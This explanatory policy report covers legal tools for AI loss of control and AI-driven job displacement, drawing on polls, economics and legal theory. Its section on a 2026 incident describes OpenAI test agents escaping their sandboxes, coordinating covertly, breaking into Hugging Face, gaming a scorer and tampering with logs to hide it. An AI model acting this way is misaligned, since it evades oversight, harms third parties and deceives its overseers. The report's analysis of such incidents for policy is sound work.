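# Using law to address AI loss of control and job displacement

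## The two concerns and the points at which law can act

Much of the demand for laws on artificial intelligence (AI) comes from two concerns. One is loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside what its developer or user intended and they cannot promptly stop or correct it. The other is job displacement, in which people lose their jobs, or the openings for a kind of job disappear, because AI or other automation now does the work. Proposed laws range from permits for training the largest models to taxes on software that replaces workers. Because the two concerns involve very different kinds of event, a legal tool that suits one may do nothing to address the other.

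### Loss of control

Some definitions of loss of control are broader than others. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that governments initiated at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, limits the term to cases where one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". A chatbot that threatens a user does not meet this definition. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), requires only that people lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The opening paragraph of this section uses the term more loosely, to include small episodes that a company soon ends.

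The phrase "extremely costly or impossible" covers two outcomes that matter differently to a lawmaker, and *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its whole framework on the difference. A government can plan for a very expensive recovery, pay for it and perhaps charge someone for it, but if recovery is impossible, no court or agency can put the outcome right later.

Bengio and colleagues concentrate on what they call active loss of control, in which AI systems themselves undermine the people overseeing them. This requires three conditions. First, the system needs the capability, such as being able to hide its actions, carry out long plans or resist shutdown. Second, it needs a propensity to use that capability against its operators' intentions, which can arise without anyone intending harm. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in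 the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Third, the system needs an environment that gives it the opportunity. An agent with access to cloud computers can do things that a customer-service chatbot cannot. Lawmakers can address each condition through rules on training, testing or the permissions that a company grants its agents.

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for such a scenario and reported that experts disagreed widely about its likelihood. By September, however, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a UN body of 40 experts, had found that all three conditions had occurred together in a real incident (*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, 2026). The incident involved OpenAI's agents and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts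 AI models. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it warned that stopping this incident gives no assurance about more capable agents.

In passive loss of control, people come to rely on AI for decisions and other important functions until they can no longer take them back. This can happen even if no system hides anything or resists them. Suppose a bank lets software approve its loans, stops training loan officers and after fifteen years employs nobody who could do the work by hand. The bank could easily have reversed each step when it took it. Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that the same process across a whole society could end in catastrophe without any hostile AI. Institutions serve people partly because they need people to run them, and they need people less as AI takes over the labour and the thinking. *Dimensional Characterization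 and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes one such path, in which job losses eventually leave people unable to afford basic needs.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes these gradual scenarios for all assuming that AI progress will continue uninterrupted while human influence shrinks. People may also choose to release a highly autonomous system, a case that fits neither description well. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats this as a serious possibility.

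### Job displacement

Official statistics define job displacement narrowly. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Nearly two-thirds of long-tenured displaced workers were reemployed in January 2026* (2026), counts people as displaced if they lost or left a job because the employer closed or moved, had too little work for them, or abolished their position or shift. Its headline figures cover only people who had held the job for at least three years. None of the categories is specific to technology, so the figures don't distinguish a position abolished because of AI from one abolished because sales fell.

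Economists often use "displacement" to mean the loss of tasks rather than whole jobs. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) describes automation as taking tasks away from workers, while new tasks in which people have the advantage bring labour back in. A worker can lose half of her tasks and keep her job, and much of AI's effect so far has been task change of this kind. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) attributes about 52% of the shift in job advertisements to changes in which jobs firms hire for, and about 39% to rewritten tasks within comparable jobs.

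Reduced hiring is harder to see than a layoff, because the person who loses out never worked at the firm. Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, studied 5,414 firms that already bought software from GitHub, a platform for managing code. Some had a contract review scheduled soon after GitHub launched its AI coding assistant, and others had one later. Because the dates were fixed before the product existed, the researchers could separate the effect of the assistant from the habits of firms that like new technology. Adoption cut quarterly technical hiring by 29%, from roughly 55 people per firm to 39, and departures did not rise. Nobody was displaced under the bureau's definition, but the wider definition at the start of this section includes the missing openings.

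Wages can also fall without the job disappearing. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of an online freelance market in which writing jobs fell by 2% in the four months after ChatGPT's release, while writers' monthly earnings fell by 5.2%. They also report that automating the tasks in a job that require expertise tends to lower its pay and open it to more people, while automating the tasks a beginner could do tends to raise its pay and open it to fewer.

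These distinctions determine what a given law can affect. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a labour market that starts with 250 positions and finds that introducing AI workers at 70% of the human wage leaves about 12 fewer people in work. With dismissals banned, about 5 people still lose out, because AI fills openings that would otherwise have gone to people. This is only a model, but its result is consistent with Raymond and Dillon on the main point, which is that a rule about layoffs does not cover hiring.

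### How legal tools change behaviour

A statute, which is a law passed by a legislature, changes behaviour by attaching a consequence, such as a fine or a court order, to specified conduct. A company then considers both the consequence and the chance that it will be enforced. Statutes also create most of the other legal tools, since an agency can license or fine only where a legislature has given it the power. But amending a statute takes another vote, and by then the technology it describes may be out of date.

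An agency rule fills in the details of a statute. Congress might require "reasonable" testing of AI models, for example, and leave an agency to specify the tests. In the United States, the agency usually publishes a draft, takes public comments and then issues a final rule that binds companies much as a statute does. The agency can revise the rule without a new act of Congress, but it has to stay within the power Congress gave it. Since 2024, US courts have decided where that power ends without deferring to the agency's reading of the statute.

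A licensing requirement makes an activity illegal until a regulator approves it. A drug company in the United States cannot sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration has accepted the evidence for it, so the company pays for trials it might otherwise skip. The regulator can attach conditions to the licence and withdraw it later. Licensing depends on officials who understand applications well enough to know when to refuse them.

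A disclosure duty requires a company to tell someone about its conduct but leaves the conduct lawful. It works mainly through other people's reactions. Investors may sell, a regulator may open an inquiry, and a worker who gets 60 days' notice of a layoff can start looking for another job. The duty also forces managers to collect information they may have preferred not to have. It has very little effect if nobody who receives the information can act on it.

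Liability makes a party pay for harm it causes, and the prospect of paying changes what it does beforehand. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2008) sets out the standard model. A firm spends x on care. The probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, and an accident causes harm h. The socially best level of care minimises x + p(x)h. Under strict liability, the firm pays for every accident it causes, so its expected cost is the same sum and it chooses the best level. Under negligence, it pays only if its care fell below the standard set by the courts, and if that standard is at the best level, the firm meets it. Suppose an accident would cause $100 million in harm, and $1 million of testing would cut its probability from 5% to 2%. The testing reduces expected harm by $3 million, so a firm that expects to pay the damages will buy it.

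The incentive weakens in predictable ways. A careful firm under the negligence rule pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it does too much of the risky activity. A firm whose assets are smaller than the harm cannot pay in full, which lawyers call the judgment-proof problem. Some injurers escape liability because nobody can trace the harm to them. If victims can hold a firm liable for only one in four of the harms it causes, Shavell's formula would set damages at four times the harm.

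A tax raises the price of an activity and leaves the choice to whoever pays it. Shavell notes that a tax based on expected harm, unlike liability, does not require the firm to have assets as large as the damage. The rate determines whether the tax changes the firm's choice. If software costs $30,000 a year and the worker whose job it can do costs $50,000, a tax of $10,000 a year raises money but does not save the job. The employer has a financial reason to keep the worker only if the tax exceeds $20,000.

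Social insurance pools the risk of job loss. Employers or workers pay in, and people who lose their jobs draw benefits, whoever or whatever was to blame. It does little to prevent job loss, but a few months of income can let someone wait for a suitable job instead of taking the first one offered. It can also affect employers. US states, for example, generally charge higher unemployment-insurance taxes to firms whose former workers claim more.

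### Compute thresholds, open-weight models and preemption

Legislators who want to regulate only the most capable AI models, often called frontier models, need a test for which models those are. Many use a threshold for training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common threshold is 10^26 operations, which would take ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second without a break, about 116 days. Such a threshold is useful because a developer can estimate training compute before training starts, when nobody can yet test what the model does. But training compute is only an indirect measure of danger. Bengio and colleagues report that a growing share of improvement comes from techniques applied after initial training, including giving a model more computing power while it answers. A model below the threshold can therefore become more capable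 than its training compute suggests.

An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, because its developer has published its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Users can run it on their own machines, adapt it to a minority language or study its flaws, but they can also remove its safeguards. Websites can take down their copies, but as Bengio and colleagues point out, nobody can recall copies that people have already saved. An order to shut down a model therefore works only while its developer still controls whether it runs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, so a capability that a government restricts in closed models may be available in a downloadable one within about a year.

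Under the US Constitution, federal law overrides, or preempts, conflicting state law. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023), Congress can preempt state law expressly in the text of a statute. Courts can also infer preemption, either because federal regulation leaves no room for state rules on the subject or because a state law conflicts with the federal one, which can include obstructing Congress's purpose. Congress can protect state laws with a savings clause. Supporters of preemption want one national rule and federal expertise, while opponents value states' freedom to experiment and the role of state courts in compensating victims. A weak federal AI act with broad preemption could leave less regulation in force than no federal act at all.

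### Before, during and after

Lawmakers can act before a company builds an AI system or replaces a worker, while it is doing so, or after harm has occurred. The next two sections cover the public debate and the evidence. The sections after that cover the legal instruments, roughly in the order they take effect.

| | Loss of control | Job displacement |
|---|---|---|
| Before | Permits, pauses and bans; safety plans and outside audits | Limits on replacing workers; layoff notices |
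| During | Incident reports; orders to shut a model down | Reporting on AI's effect on jobs; taxes on automation |
| After | Liability for harm | Unemployment insurance and retraining |

The boundaries between these stages are loose. Liability is imposed after an accident, but if it helps at all, it does so beforehand by encouraging caution. International agreements can apply at any stage. This report covers them after the domestic tools for loss of control because a rival country can undo any of those tools.

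### Why the two concerns test law differently

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* gives four considerations for choosing between setting safety rules in advance and making injurers pay for harm afterwards: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) shows that neither approach is enough by itself, because regulators know too little and firms may not be sued or may be unable to pay.

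For a severe loss of control, most of this favours acting early. The harm could exceed any company's assets, and in the worst case there would be no functioning court in which to sue. Few companies can afford to train a frontier model, so a regulator would have only a few to supervise. But developers understand their systems far better than any official does, which weighs against acting early. Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem an evidence dilemma, because acting early can entrench rules that do not work, while waiting for proof can leave society exposed. When the harm is irreversible, waiting looks like the worse mistake, though that depends on how likely one thinks the harm is.

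Which legal measures would help also depends on how quickly control is lost. The Institute for Security and Technology, in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, expects the loss to be gradual, with signs that people could detect in time to intervene. Incident reports and shutdown orders would be useful in that case, but if the loss were sudden, protection would depend almost entirely on what governments had required before the system ran.

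Job displacement poses almost the opposite legal problem. The harm is often recoverable (about two-thirds of the long-tenured workers in the Bureau of Labor Statistics survey had found work again), so help afterwards can still be useful. But an employer that buys software and hires fewer people has generally broken no law, and a rejected applicant has nobody to sue. Each employer's decision also tends to look small. The hiring cuts that Raymond and Dillon measured came to less than 0.2% of a typical firm's workforce per quarter, too few to trigger a mass-layoff law even if they had been dismissals. A regulator would have to watch thousands of employers making ordinary choices, so taxes and insurance have a larger place here because they apply to everyone without any finding of fault.

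Passive loss of control could be as permanent as an AI system's escape, but like job displacement, it would come about through lawful decisions at thousands of separate organisations. There would be no single system to order shut down and no obvious defendant for a victim to sue.

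## How politicians, companies and the public describe the risks

Most Americans worry about both losing control of AI and losing jobs to it, and pollsters get different answers about which is worse depending on how they ask. Politicians, companies and unions describe the risks in ways that favour particular laws. Someone who sees AI as a race with China will want different laws from someone who sees it as a way for employers to gain power over their staff.

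### Which concern ranks higher

The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 adults between September 24 and 28, 2026. About 8 in 10 said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the US government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). People could rate both goals as important, so the poll does not show which they consider more important.

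In other surveys, slightly more people worry about job loss than about losing control of AI. *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (Ipsos, 2025), a poll of 4,446 adults for Reuters in August 2025, found that 71% were concerned that AI would put too many people permanently out of work, and 67% thought it would have unpredictable consequences that people could not control. But more wanted the government to regulate AI for public safety (68%) than for economic stability (61%).

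*Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026), written by a pollster for a technology think tank and published in July, reports that voters who had to choose leaned towards economic disruption as a greater concern than AI falling out of human control. The order was reversed in an August survey by JUST Capital, a non-profit that studies what the public wants from companies, but that question went only to people who already supported a pause in AI development. Of these, 20% most wanted safety or loss of control addressed, and 10% job loss. Both surveys came before September 2026, when warnings from inside the AI companies became major news, so the order may have changed since.

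Poll questions about uncontrolled AI can also capture fear of people misusing AI. In *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026), 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. When asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. Much of the 73% may therefore reflect fear of misuse, which calls for different laws than loss of control does.

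Wording matters even more for jobs. Fewer people say they are worried when asked about their own household than about the whole country, and fewer still when asked about their own job. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) and *Americans Cool Toward AI* (Gallup, 2026) report answers about the number of jobs in the country. The poll behind *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out of work* (Reuters, 2026) asked about the respondent's own household, and in March the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked workers about their own jobs.

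| Subject of the question | Date and respondents | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| US jobs over the next 20 years (McClain and Park) | June 2026, 3,488 adults | 71% expect fewer |
| US jobs over the next 10 years (Gallup) | 2026, adults | 79% expect fewer |
| Someone in the household losing work (Reuters) | June 2026, adults | 53% worry |
| Own job becoming obsolete (Quinnipiac University Poll) | March 2026, employed adults | 30% very or somewhat concerned |

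Three of these pollsters had asked the same question before, and all three recorded a rise. Gallup's figure was up from 73% in 2025, Pew's was up from 64% in 2024, and the share of workers worried about their own job was up from 21% in April 2025. Pew's increase was especially large among adults under 30, from 61% to 73%.

### What people want the government to do

Support for regulation is broad. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the progressive polling project Navigator Research, found that 66% wanted more regulation and 12% wanted less. Majorities of Democrats (74%), independents (56%) and Republicans (61%) wanted more. Quinnipiac found that 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development.

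Some poll questions make regulation easy to support, however. In a September poll of 1,277 adults, described in *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (Reuters, 2026), 73% thought developing AI "safely and responsibly" was more important than keeping a lead over other countries, but few people would want it developed irresponsibly. A harder test is to offer regulation alongside a stricter option. The AI Policy Institute, a group that campaigns for AI safety rules, did this in *The AI Safety Majority*. Voters preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and to a ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%. In Quinnipiac's poll, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. A politician can fairly cite these polls in support of tougher rules, but the polls are much weaker evidence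 of support for a permanent ban.

Many of the same people doubt that the government could regulate AI well. Pew surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026, and *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 67% had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively. Navigator Research found that people most trusted independent experts outside government and industry. It also found that AI ranked behind inflation and the economy as a priority, which may explain why such lopsided polls have not led Congress to act.

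### Five ways of framing the problem

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, present loss of control as something a few rich companies are doing to everyone else. A September press release from the senator's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, gives the aim as stopping "AI oligarchs from building machines humans cannot control". This links an unfamiliar technical danger to an old complaint about corporate power. On this view, the companies' voluntary promises are worth little, and the two politicians propose banning superintelligence, which is AI that exceeds human abilities in all areas.

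President Trump describes AI as a race. "Whoever wins superintelligence wins," he said in September, rejecting what he called a "globalist scheme to control" the technology (*AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, Roll Call, 2026). On this view, the main danger is that China builds superintelligence first, and any rule that slows development makes that more likely. Voters seem less persuaded. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that in an April Change Research survey of 2,702 registered voters, a majority preferred stricter regulation even when told that the United States might lose its lead as a result.

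Others start from a principle of human oversight. In November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. A month earlier, Pope Leo XIV had told a group of AI scientists that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight. He also warned that giving AI systems legal personhood could obscure human responsibility. People with very different views can accept this principle, partly because it doesn't specify who oversees AI or what happens when they fail.

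Unions are most concerned about employers' control over workers. In *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (Economic Policy Institute, 2026), union federations and their allies blame "persistent power imbalances in the labor market" for making AI's effects on workers worse. Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts uses similar language in his *AI Accountability Agenda*. The agenda covers software that replaces workers, as well as software that monitors them, sets their shifts and helps decide whom to fire. Workers can suffer most of these harms without losing their jobs, so unemployment benefits would do little for them and they would need rights against their employers.

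Opponents of strict rules emphasise lost innovation. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that slowing AI down would lead to deaths that the technology could have prevented. Any such deaths are easy to overlook, because patients don't know which treatments a delay kept from them. They are also very hard to measure, and without an estimate of how much delay each rule would cause, the argument applies equally to useful and pointless rules. Even Casar accepts part of the argument. He told reporters that his bill would not pause all AI and spoke of the technology's potential for medical breakthroughs.

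### Company warnings as evidence

Company leaders have warned about both risks, and Sanders treats their statements as admissions. In his press release, he says the heads of the major AI companies "publicly acknowledge" that the technology is escaping their control, and he lists past promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause if they could not keep their systems safe. This reasoning resembles a rule of evidence in American courts that can give special weight to a statement that damages the person who made it, because people rarely invent facts that hurt them.

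That reasoning fails if the statement helps the speaker. Axios notes in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) that some critics regard talk of doom as another form of industry hype. Such talk implies that the product is very powerful. On the day Sanders announced his bill, OpenAI released a new model, and its president, Greg Brockman, said it might qualify as artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most mental tasks. That claim could please investors even if it worried legislators.

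Some people also suspect that large companies want rules their smaller rivals cannot afford. A $5 million audit is a minor expense for a company with billions in revenue but could put a start-up out of business. Brockman's political spending does not fit this theory well, however. *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them* (The Star, 2026) lists Brockman and Andreessen among the billionaires who have put tens of millions of dollars into electing AI-friendly candidates and lobbying for light regulation. A company trying to shut out competitors with expensive licences would presumably want heavier regulation.

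A warning can be profitable and still be true, so motive alone is little reason to accept or dismiss it. It helps to consider what the person gave up by speaking out. An Anthropic researcher resigned in September over the possibility that AI could threaten human existence, which is difficult to explain as marketing. The public seems able to believe a warning without trusting the people who give it. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, yet *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) describes a Politico poll in which most Americans accepted those leaders' warnings that AI could destroy humanity.

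The companies have been less consistent about jobs. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years. OpenAI's Sam Altman has more recently played down the idea of a "jobs apocalypse", according to *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life* (TechRadar, 2026). Here too, a warning can help sell the product, because an employer may take a forecast of mass replacement to mean lower wage bills.

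### Whether talk of catastrophe distracts from job loss

Critics of catastrophe warnings often say that they draw attention away from harms already under way. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (PNAS, 2025), using three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. They registered their plans in advance so that they could not choose a favourable analysis afterwards. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but not less concerned about immediate harms. Participants remained much more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

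This is good evidence against the claim that worrying more about one risk must mean worrying less about another. The polls also count against it, since concern about jobs rose between 2024 and 2026 while warnings of catastrophe were becoming more common. But a few headlines in a survey influence people much less than months of news coverage, and the experiments did not study legislators. Voters can worry about both risks at once, but legislative committees have limited time, and time they spend on superintelligence is not available for layoffs.

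It is unclear whether bills about catastrophe crowd out worker protection in practice. Casar, at least, has worked on both. Besides the superintelligence ban, he and Senator Elizabeth Warren have proposed a tax on AI use to pay for jobs programmes, as reported in *Fearing Mass Job Loss, Working-Class US Voters Believe Government Must Act* (Common Dreams). In their letter, the unions also complain that the Senate had not considered comprehensive AI legislation of any kind nearly two years after a bipartisan group published its plan. If they are right, general inaction hindered worker protection more than competition from catastrophe bills did. A proper test would compare the number of hearings, staff hours and bills on each subject before and after a burst of alarming news.

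The experiments don't address a narrower version of the objection. Congress could pass a law on superintelligence, tell voters it had dealt with AI, and lose interest. Such a law might do nothing about the ordinary office software that is reducing hiring now.

### Coalitions and where they split

About 4 in 10 Americans in the AP-NORC poll trusted neither Democrats nor Republicans on AI, and most people in both parties thought it important to protect workers and keep AI under human control. The parties differ more on how serious the risks are. In *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (YouGov, 2026), 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious. Republicans in the AP-NORC poll also gave more weight to economic growth and competition with China, which makes it harder for their representatives to support a pause that China does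 not join.

Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, are unlikely allies in opposing data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI. In the poll covered by The Star, 65% of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their community, mainly because of electricity costs, water use and noise. A company could satisfy many of these opponents by paying for its own power and building somewhere remote, without making its models safer or protecting office jobs. The AI Policy Institute found that voters preferred allowing a data centre under rules on safety, security, transparency, extreme risks and worker protection to a flat ban, though only by 47% to 38%.

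Unions and AI safety groups have also begun to work together. The letter to Congress was signed by the AFL-CIO, the main US union federation, and the Writers Guild of America West, along with Encode AI and the Future of Life Institute, which campaign on the dangers of advanced AI. They agree that federal law should set a minimum and leave states free to go further. They could disagree once Congress starts writing the details, because a safety group might accept a well-tested model that replaces thousands of clerks, while a union might accept a poorly tested one if its members had a say in how employers used it.

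Safety advocates disagree about how far to go. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, said Sanders and Casar "deserve credit" for taking superintelligence seriously, but he called for "a more measured approach" and did not endorse their ban. Casar said that some people, including some in the technology industry, objected to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. Some company leaders have asked for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up, but Trump, who shares the industry's dislike of strict rules, has opposed one because of China.

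## What the evidence shows about escaped AI systems and lost jobs

The evidence on loss of control consists of one well-documented incident from July 2026 and a few others that companies have described only briefly. Economists studying AI's effect on jobs have millions of payroll records but disagree about what they mean.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can find and use security flaws. The agents worked in isolated virtual computers, called sandboxes, with no direct internet access. Some of the tasks may be impossible, and no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of them. Most of the agents behind the break-in ran on a research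 model that OpenAI never planned to release, but GPT-5.6 Sol, now publicly available, was also involved.

Agents had been getting around the sandboxes for two months by then. On May 12, during a training run, one agent left a note for others in a software store that many sandboxes shared. Agents that were supposed to work separately then used the store as a message board, and by May 26 one had reached the internet. On July 10, an agent found working Hugging Face login credentials that were publicly exposed. Over the next three days, agents used the credentials and previously unknown security flaws to break into the company's systems.

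Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI, where they could read 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets.

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups that study AI risk, to examine the agents' behaviour. According to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, the groups counted about 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages on the message board, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

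OpenAI first said that the agents were after the test answers. METR and Redwood concluded that the agents already had a way to produce answers and mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it into accepting those answers. Greenblatt (2026) adds in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents found this universal cheat within four hours, then spent days trying to disguise it, partly by tampering with logs. The disguise was unnecessary because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not run the check they were trying to evade.

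### Missed warnings and consequences

People at OpenAI saw signs of trouble at least three times before the break-in.

| Date | What people at OpenAI saw | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant this was |
| June 27 | A security alert, which staff traced to agents using the message board to move through the network | On-call staff decided that the evaluation could continue |
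| July 4–8 | An outage in the software store, after heavy use by agents | Staff removed exposed credentials, rebuilt the store and restarted the tests |
| July 19 | An alert about unusual account activity | Staff began stopping the tests and investigating |

Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. It stopped the activity on its systems and announced the attack on July 16, without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe. OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents on July 20, nine days after they first ran code on Hugging Face's servers, and said so publicly on July 21.

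The known damage was modest. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products. The company paused some training, delayed a new model and tightened its monitoring. Staff who receive a severe alert must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, and other states asked it to preserve documents. (The section on incident reports covers whether any law required OpenAI to report the incident.) In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta each said that their own models had also hacked real systems during testing.

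### Loss of control or a failure of security

OpenAI did not promptly stop the agents, so the incident was a loss of control in the broad sense. It did not meet the stricter definition in the *International AI Safety Report*, because OpenAI regained control without extreme cost. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" showing that loss-of-control incidents are now possible.

Some security specialists see the incident as a management failure. Marcus Hutchins, a cybersecurity expert quoted in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, described OpenAI's announcement as publicity first and an admission of fault second. On this view, talk of rogue AI makes that failure sound like a scientific event, when the company ran software built to break into computers, turned off many of its protections and let the test continue after an alarm.

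OpenAI's own findings support much of this. It had switched off safeguards that it uses in public products to measure the most the models could do. When it later restored the instructions and software that surround the public ChatGPT, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. It also found that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. But OpenAI had already studied the incident and knew what to look for, so monitoring may do less well against behaviour that nobody has seen before.

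But this differed from an ordinary security failure, which lets in an attacker who already wants to get in. No person chose Hugging Face as a target or told the agents to work together, and when staff wiped the message board, agents built another one. Training may also have made things worse. OpenAI found cases in which agents were rewarded for cheating by exploiting their surroundings, which encourages more of the same. Stronger security would not remove that tendency. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports a similar view from researchers, that better security controls alone will not prevent repeats as agents improve.

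The break-in seems to have been both a security failure and a loss of control. Better security would probably have prevented it, but OpenAI needed so much security because of how the agents behaved. The label matters in law because a security failure raises familiar duties to protect computers and respond to alarms, while a loss of control also raises the question of how companies train their models.

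### What the incident does not show

The agents were trying to score well on a test, not to operate independently of OpenAI. In its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) described them as "hyperfocused" on the test, and OpenAI did not report in either of its posts that a model had copied itself to computers elsewhere. The agents did gather more access than their tasks needed, and they kept a foothold in an application at a third company, Modal. They did this in pursuit of the test score, but the same behaviour would be worrying in a system with longer-term aims.

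People were able to shut off the AI in this incident. Hugging Face ended the activity on its servers, and OpenAI deactivated the research model and locked away its weights. They were delayed because people did not know what was happening. Some agents also refused to take part. One wrote that the other agents were "clearly" hacking infrastructure and that it should not join them. Some tried to stop the transfer of private data.

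It is also hard to say how often such episodes happen. Most of the public evidence comes from OpenAI, which has not published the instructions it gave the agents. The outside investigators spent six days at the company and examined only July 7 to 13, a period OpenAI chose. They could read about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, which is far more than outsiders usually see, but they could not count similar episodes in the months before.

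### Layoffs that employers attribute to AI

The most quoted number on AI and jobs comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs. The firm counts the job cuts that US employers announce and sorts them by the reason each employer gives. CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese news story on the firm's figures, reports that employers attributed 142,393 cuts to AI from January to November 2026, or 21% of the total. The firm's own *Challenger Report* (2025) gives 54,694 for the same months of 2025, or about 5% of the total.

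AI's share rose partly because other cuts fell. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, puts the total for all reasons at 692,510, down 41% from 2025, with government cuts down 92%. If the total had stayed at its 2025 level, AI's share would have been about 12%. The monthly numbers also vary widely. Employers attributed 20,992 cuts to AI in November, more than 16 times as many as in October. A few large announcements are a more likely explanation than a sudden change in what AI can do. The figures also count planned cuts, some of which extend over several years. Procter & Gamble said in November that it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Even if all 142,393 cuts attributed to AI took place, they would amount to fewer than one in a thousand American jobs.

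Employers have reasons to blame AI for job cuts it did not cause, a practice critics call AI-washing. A chief executive who hired too many people or lost customers may prefer to tell investors that the company is becoming more efficient. An employer may also cut jobs because it expects AI to do the work eventually, or because it needs the money to buy AI. In both cases, the software has not yet replaced anyone. An employer's claim that AI caused job cuts is easier to believe if it includes details. Challenger and Lightcast, a labour-data company, advise that a layoff plan should name the work that AI changes, according to Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026).

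The count can also be too low. An employer that fears a dispute with its staff or politicians can attribute the cuts to "restructuring", the reason employers gave for 128,255 cuts in the first eleven months of 2025. Amazon cut more than 30,000 jobs in the months after October 2025 while investing heavily in AI, but Briefly's *If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn't showing it* notes that the company said it was reducing bureaucracy. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether that was the whole reason. State forms that ask employers about AI directly, which a later section covers, rely on the same self-reporting. The count also misses companies that stop hiring without laying anyone off.

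### Payroll records and young workers

Payroll records avoid this problem because nobody has to give a reason. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP for firms that together employ between 3.5 and 5 million people. The paper ranks occupations by exposure to AI, meaning how many of their tasks a language model could do or speed up, and divides them into five groups. It then compares workers aged 22 to 25 in the two most exposed groups with workers of the same age in the other three.

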